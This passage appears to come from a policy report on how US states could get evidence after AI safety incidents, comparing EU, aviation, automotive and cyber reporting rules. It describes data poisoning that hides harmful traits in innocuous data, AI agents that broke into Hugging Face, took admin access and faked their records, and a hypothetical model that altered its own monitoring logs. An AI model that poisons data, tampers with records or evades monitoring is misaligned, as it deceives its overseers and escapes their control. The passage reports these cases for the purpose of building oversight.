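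Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misbehave. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from an ordinary source. Neither people nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the numbers.

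The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so investigators may learn more from a record of which model produced the data than from the data itself. This also makes it seem more important that Wijk and colleagues, in the Hugging Face investigation, could not examine whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for them. OpenAI did stop work on models derived from the research model, and it now plans to check models that it uses as teachers for others.

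In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues adapted the technique to ordinary-looking text and found that the hidden trait could survive even when another model rewrote every example. Their attack also worked on several different models, so using models with different origins may not be a reliable safeguard. They poisoned the data deliberately, and it is unclear how often traits spread unnoticed in normal training.

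### What each artifact can show

Each kind of artifact permits a different comparison, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Artifact | What it can show | Comparison it permits | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and prompts | What the model received, wrote and did | Rerun the incident with one instruction or permission changed | Entries may be missing or faked, and written reasoning may not reflect the real process |
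| Final weights | Whether the model still has the tendency, and how widely it appears | Run the same model in many setups, or several models in one | When and how the tendency arose |
| Checkpoints | When in training the tendency appeared | Run earlier and later versions in the same setup | Which of the many changes between them was responsible |
| Training data | Examples that may have taught the behaviour | Retrain without the suspect examples | Harmless-looking data may carry the trait |
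| Reinforcement-learning environments | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Retrain with the loophole closed | Whether a smaller or cheaper retraining run would behave like the original |

In practice, investigators need logs first, because without them they don't know what to reproduce. Logs are also the easiest evidence to lose. In the Hugging Face case, resets of the agents' computers had erased records of a few percent of their activity, and the agents had gained administrator access to the message store before OpenAI copied it. The outside team thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out.

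Even an investigator with every artifact in the table could miss a failure by chance when rerunning the model. If a model sabotages code in 12% of runs, ten runs in a row will all be clean about 28% of the time. The investigator needs 37 runs to bring the chance of missing the sabotage below 1%. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, that takes about 4,600 runs, and each run may take an agent days.

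Some incidents can't be rerun. The attack on Hugging Face depended on a few of the agents finding exposed passwords and flaws that the companies have since fixed. A faithful rerun would need all the agents, the same flaws and a copy of Hugging Face, and it might still turn out differently if one agent found something different. Investigators can test individual agents instead, but those tests cover only part of the incident.

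Retraining a frontier model to test one suspect environment could cost as much as the original run, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training. Even a perfect retraining experiment can mislead. If two environments each taught a model to falsify its records, and either was enough to cause the behavior, removing only one would not prevent it. Investigators who tested the environments separately would see no effect from either, and would find the cause only if they thought to remove both at once.

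## Proposals for obtaining evidence after a report

The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in saw the evidence because OpenAI gave them access. An official who receives a four-item report has no such access, and nobody has tested whether the states' general subpoena powers could compel it. Other laws and industries give officials more than a company's own account. Some of their methods would transfer to AI fairly easily, but one of the best known is weaker than it sounds.

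### A second report that gives the cause

The simplest change would be to keep the short first report and require a fuller one later. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, already works this way. The Code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists nine items that a developer must provide about a serious incident, of which seven go into the first report and the other two can come later.

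| Information | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident happened | One date | Start and end dates, in the first report |
| The harm and who suffered it | Not required | First report |
| Which model was involved | Not required | First report |
| What happened | A short and plain statement | The chain of events, in the first report |
| What material exists on the model's role | Not required | First report |
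| The company's response, and its advice to officials | Not required | First report |
| Root cause | Not required | Final report at the latest |
| Connected patterns, such as near misses | Not required | Final report at the latest |

The deadlines for the first report match the AI Act's limits of two, ten and 15 days, with an extra five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

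Suppose these rules had applied to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation on 20 July 2026, so its first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. If it had resolved the incident on 31 August, the root-cause analysis would have been due by 30 October. OpenAI actually published its technical report on 26 August, so a large developer could probably meet this timetable without much trouble.

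The item about available material might be the most useful to an official. In the March 2027 example, in which a model altered its monitoring records, the developer would have to describe the logs and other material that show what the model did, so officials would know what to ask for.

The main objection is that the developer still writes the final report. A root-cause analysis under the Code must describe the inputs, the model's outputs, any safeguards that failed and other contributing factors. Training could be one of those factors, but the Code doesn't name it, so a developer could describe only a bad prompt and a missing filter. A state that copied this design should ask whether the developer ran earlier checkpoints in the same setup, and what happened. The developer also has some control over the final deadline, because an incident counts as resolved only once the developer has adopted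 corrective measures.

The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But the European Commission has legal powers to enforce the rules, and could use them from 2 August 2026 to request information or access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A state that copied only the second report would get a better account of the incident but would still have no way to check it.

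New York's DFS office could probably require a second report through its rulemaking power, while California would need a new law. Neither state should copy the Code's triggers without changes. Under those triggers, the developer in the March example might not have to report to the EU, because its model didn't hurt anyone or break into any systems.

### Keeping the evidence

A root-cause report can draw only on records that still exist when someone writes it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission worries that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before the developer knows anything is wrong. The Code requires signatories to keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this might not protect a checkpoint that nobody had thought to examine.

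The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) explicitly requires companies that must report a major cyberattack to preserve the relevant data as well (U.S. Code, *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*). Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), including which data companies must keep and for how long. In April 2024, CISA proposed requiring them to keep material such as log entries and forensic artifacts for two years.

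These duties are not yet in force because they take effect only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule. Congress required CISA to finish the rule within 18 months of proposing it, by October 2025. CISA did not send it to the White House until 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

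CIRCIA's subpoena power is also limited. Under the U.S. Code, CISA's director can use it only if there is reason to believe that a company failed to report an attack and the company hasn't adequately answered a request for information within 72 hours. The director probably can't subpoena a company that reports on time but explains little. Even a valid subpoena covers only what CISA needs to establish that an attack happened, complete the required report and assess the wider impact. An AI law that copied this power would help officials get information from a developer that didn't report an incident, but not from one that filed a short, accurate report with little useful detail.

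CIRCIA protects information that companies report, but not information that CISA obtains by subpoena, which CISA may pass to prosecutors and regulators. A company that reports is therefore safer than one that has to be subpoenaed, and California and New York could copy this arrangement.

Businesses have objected strongly to CIRCIA. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) describes complaints that CISA would receive too many minor reports to handle and would collect sensitive information from the victims of attacks. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists record-keeping among the issues that companies might still raise during the White House review. These complaints have some merit against a rule that CISA expects to cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New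 Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026), but much less when applied to the handful of companies that train frontier models.

A short preservation rule for AI could require a developer that discovers a possible critical safety incident to stop routine deletion and keep the logs, prompts, permission settings, exact weights, nearby checkpoints and relevant training environments. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* would add records of the developer's decisions, such as changes made after release and the steps for approving them. These could show, for example, why an agent had permission to edit its monitoring records.

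Storing checkpoints would cost a large developer very little. One checkpoint of a hypothetical model with two trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would fill four terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost $960 a year. Storing a hundred would cost $96,000 a year, or roughly 0.02% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

Privacy is a better objection, because logs from a public chatbot contain people's conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. A rule could limit this problem by covering only the sessions connected with the incident. The problem would be smaller in the March example, since the model was working inside the company.

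### The test records that New York dropped

The RAISE Act once had a record-keeping duty. The bill text published by the New York State Senate required a large developer to record its safety tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same duty in the version that lawmakers passed in June 2025. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used almost the same words.

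The duty ended in March 2026, when the original article was replaced. Under the replacement text from the New York State Senate, large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to record how anyone could repeat a test.

Those records would have helped an investigator find out why a test missed the behavior that was later reported. Suppose the developer in the March example had tested its model for tampering with logs before using it, and the model had passed. An investigator with the test instructions could rerun the test on the same weights. If the model now failed, the original result might have been luck or a mistake. If it passed again, the test was probably too easy or too unlike real work, and other developers using a similar test would want to know.

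The records would not have shown what caused the failure, because they covered tests rather than training or the incident logs. An outsider would also have needed access to the model to repeat the tests. Detailed test instructions can be dangerous too, for example if they explain how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. That risk is a reason to keep the records confidential, which New York's original text allowed, but not a strong reason to stop keeping them.

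### Letting someone else write the finding

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. It usually makes the aircraft's manufacturer a "party" to the investigation because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The engineers help collect the facts, and the company may propose conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

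The NTSB can also get evidence without the company's cooperation. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until investigators take charge of them, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas and have parts tested. METR and Redwood had help from OpenAI's staff, much as the NTSB gets help from a manufacturer's engineers, but they had to negotiate their questions and access with the company they were examining.

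In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing couldn't find paperwork showing who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory. Investigators still worked out that four bolts had been missing, partly from the pattern of damage on the metal. If an AI developer has deleted the logs and the checkpoint, investigators may have no comparable physical evidence from which to reconstruct them.

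During that inquiry, Boeing gave reporters information that the board hadn't released. The board responded by cutting off Boeing's access to further investigative information, but kept the company as a party. An AI investigator who depended on a developer's invitation could hardly restrict that developer's access in the same way.

Critics have long argued that manufacturers have too much influence as parties to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations, especially when they expect lawsuits. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, raised this concern. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report in about a month but takes one to two years to reach a finding, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI board would need to publish interim findings and have enough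 serious incidents to keep its specialists busy. With one or two reports a year, California couldn't justify a permanent board, though a national one might make sense.

### When a crash report leads to more questions

The closest existing model for the states may be the federal system for automated vehicles. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. As amended in 2025, the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. They must describe the crash, identify the vehicle, and state whether video or other data exist. NHTSA can follow up with detailed questions or a formal investigation, which can end in a recall.

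A 2023 crash report from the robotaxi company Cruise shows why follow-up matters. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

The car's cameras had recorded the whole event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had first shown it footage ending at the initial stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The department obtained the complete footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false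 report to influence an investigation.

Cruise knew about the dragging it left out. Lawyers hired by the company found that more than 100 employees had known about it before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Engineering consultants later found that the car tried to pull over because its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Nobody could have learned that from a statement that the car had braked and hit someone, even though such a statement would have been short, plain and true.

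The video corrected the account of what happened, and the consultants needed the car's technical data to explain why it happened. Officials investigating an AI incident would also need to establish both what happened and why, but the incident may leave no footage that a layperson can understand.

Companies complained that NHTSA's order was burdensome, and the agency raised some of the reporting thresholds in 2025. A more basic obstacle is that NHTSA already regulates vehicle safety and can force a recall, while Cal OES and the DFS office have no similar authority over AI models. A state could easily add a box for available evidence to its form, but it would need clearer power to make a developer hand that evidence over.

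### Yearly audits

Audits would let outsiders examine a company without the state having to hire many specialists. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were both considering bills with annual third-party audits. New York removed its requirement before passing the RAISE Act. Illinois adopted one in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028.

An annual audit is poorly suited to investigating an incident. If incidents happen at random through the year, the next audit will be about six months away on average, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will usually have deleted the relevant ones by then. Auditors also tend to assess compliance rather than investigate causes. Under New York's abandoned audit clause, they would have checked whether the developer followed its safety rules and whether its internal controls worked, and they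 would have seen unredacted material only as needed for that purpose. An auditor could have found that a company ignored its own incident procedure without learning why the model misbehaved.

Illinois's auditors could examine the artifacts of an earlier incident if the developer still had them and the audit's scope extended that far, but a yearly schedule doesn't guarantee either condition. The state could also require an audit after each critical safety incident and let that auditor compare checkpoints.

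SB 813 and AB 1405, California's auditing laws of September 2026, do less to help officials obtain evidence. The new registry of auditors could help an official find a qualified person quickly, but registration doesn't entitle an auditor to enter a developer's building. To examine weights or logs after an incident, an assessor would still need the developer's consent or a separate legal order.

The usual objection to auditors is that the company being checked often chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting it. The state could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer. There is also a shortage of people outside the companies who can do the work. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A legal right to inspect a training environment won't achieve much until someone outside the company can understand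 what is in it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could reach the evidence sooner than anyone else in this comparison. In the March example, an evaluator already on site could ask the engineers, on the day they found the altered records, to stop deleting logs. She might also know that the same model had tried something similar a week earlier. An auditor who arrived in the autumn would have to learn that from whatever records the company had kept.

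Her agreement with the company would determine whether she could examine the checkpoints, publish what she found or tell Cal OES. These pledges are voluntary, so a developer could narrow the terms or end the arrangement without breaking either state's incident-reporting law. Even when findings are published, parts may be withheld, as in one of METR's reports on Anthropic, which appeared with heavy redactions.

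People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's point of view. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a nuclear power plant. These inspectors answer to the government, and the plant's owner can't remove them. If legislators want embedded evaluators to investigate incidents, they could similarly protect the evaluators from removal by the company, give them a right to see artifacts, and require them to alert the state.

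### Trade secrets, weights and money

Most of the objections are strongest when the state wants to take copies away. An investigator who works on the developer's premises and publishes only the finding avoids much of the risk to trade secrets and model weights. For example, a finding that training rewarded the model for hiding unfinished work would warn other developers without giving them the code.

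Working on the developer's premises creates a different risk, because the developer could supply the wrong checkpoint or a subtly different setup. A digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file, would help, because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If a developer had to send fingerprints of its logs, weights and settings to the state with its first report, an investigator could later check that nobody had altered those files since. The state would hold only a few lines of text, which would be useless to a thief. Fingerprints can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer calculated them, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their own records while they worked.

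Officials also need a way to get new tests done, since a subpoena for existing files may not oblige a company to run any. A law could let an investigator specify the checkpoints, prompts and number of runs, and require the developer to run the tests while the investigator watches. The state would then not have to buy its own computers. The law should probably set a spending limit, because retraining a frontier model would cost far more than rerunning an agent a few hundred times.

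The cost of the investigators themselves looks manageable. Suppose New York needed two inquiries a year, each much fuller than METR and Redwood's six-day inquiry at OpenAI and costing $2 million. Split equally among six large developers, the total would come to about $670,000 each per year. New York could add this to what it already charges them, while California would need another source of funding.

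Skilled people are harder to find than money, since many work for the companies under investigation or hope to. A state could keep a small team to triage reports, hire outside specialists for the rare serious case, and bar anyone from investigating a recent employer.

Either state would need years to build that capacity, but a preservation rule could start much sooner. California could require developers to keep the evidence starting in 2027, even if nobody at Cal OES could examine it yet. An investigator hired in 2029 could then run the checkpoint from a 2027 incident.
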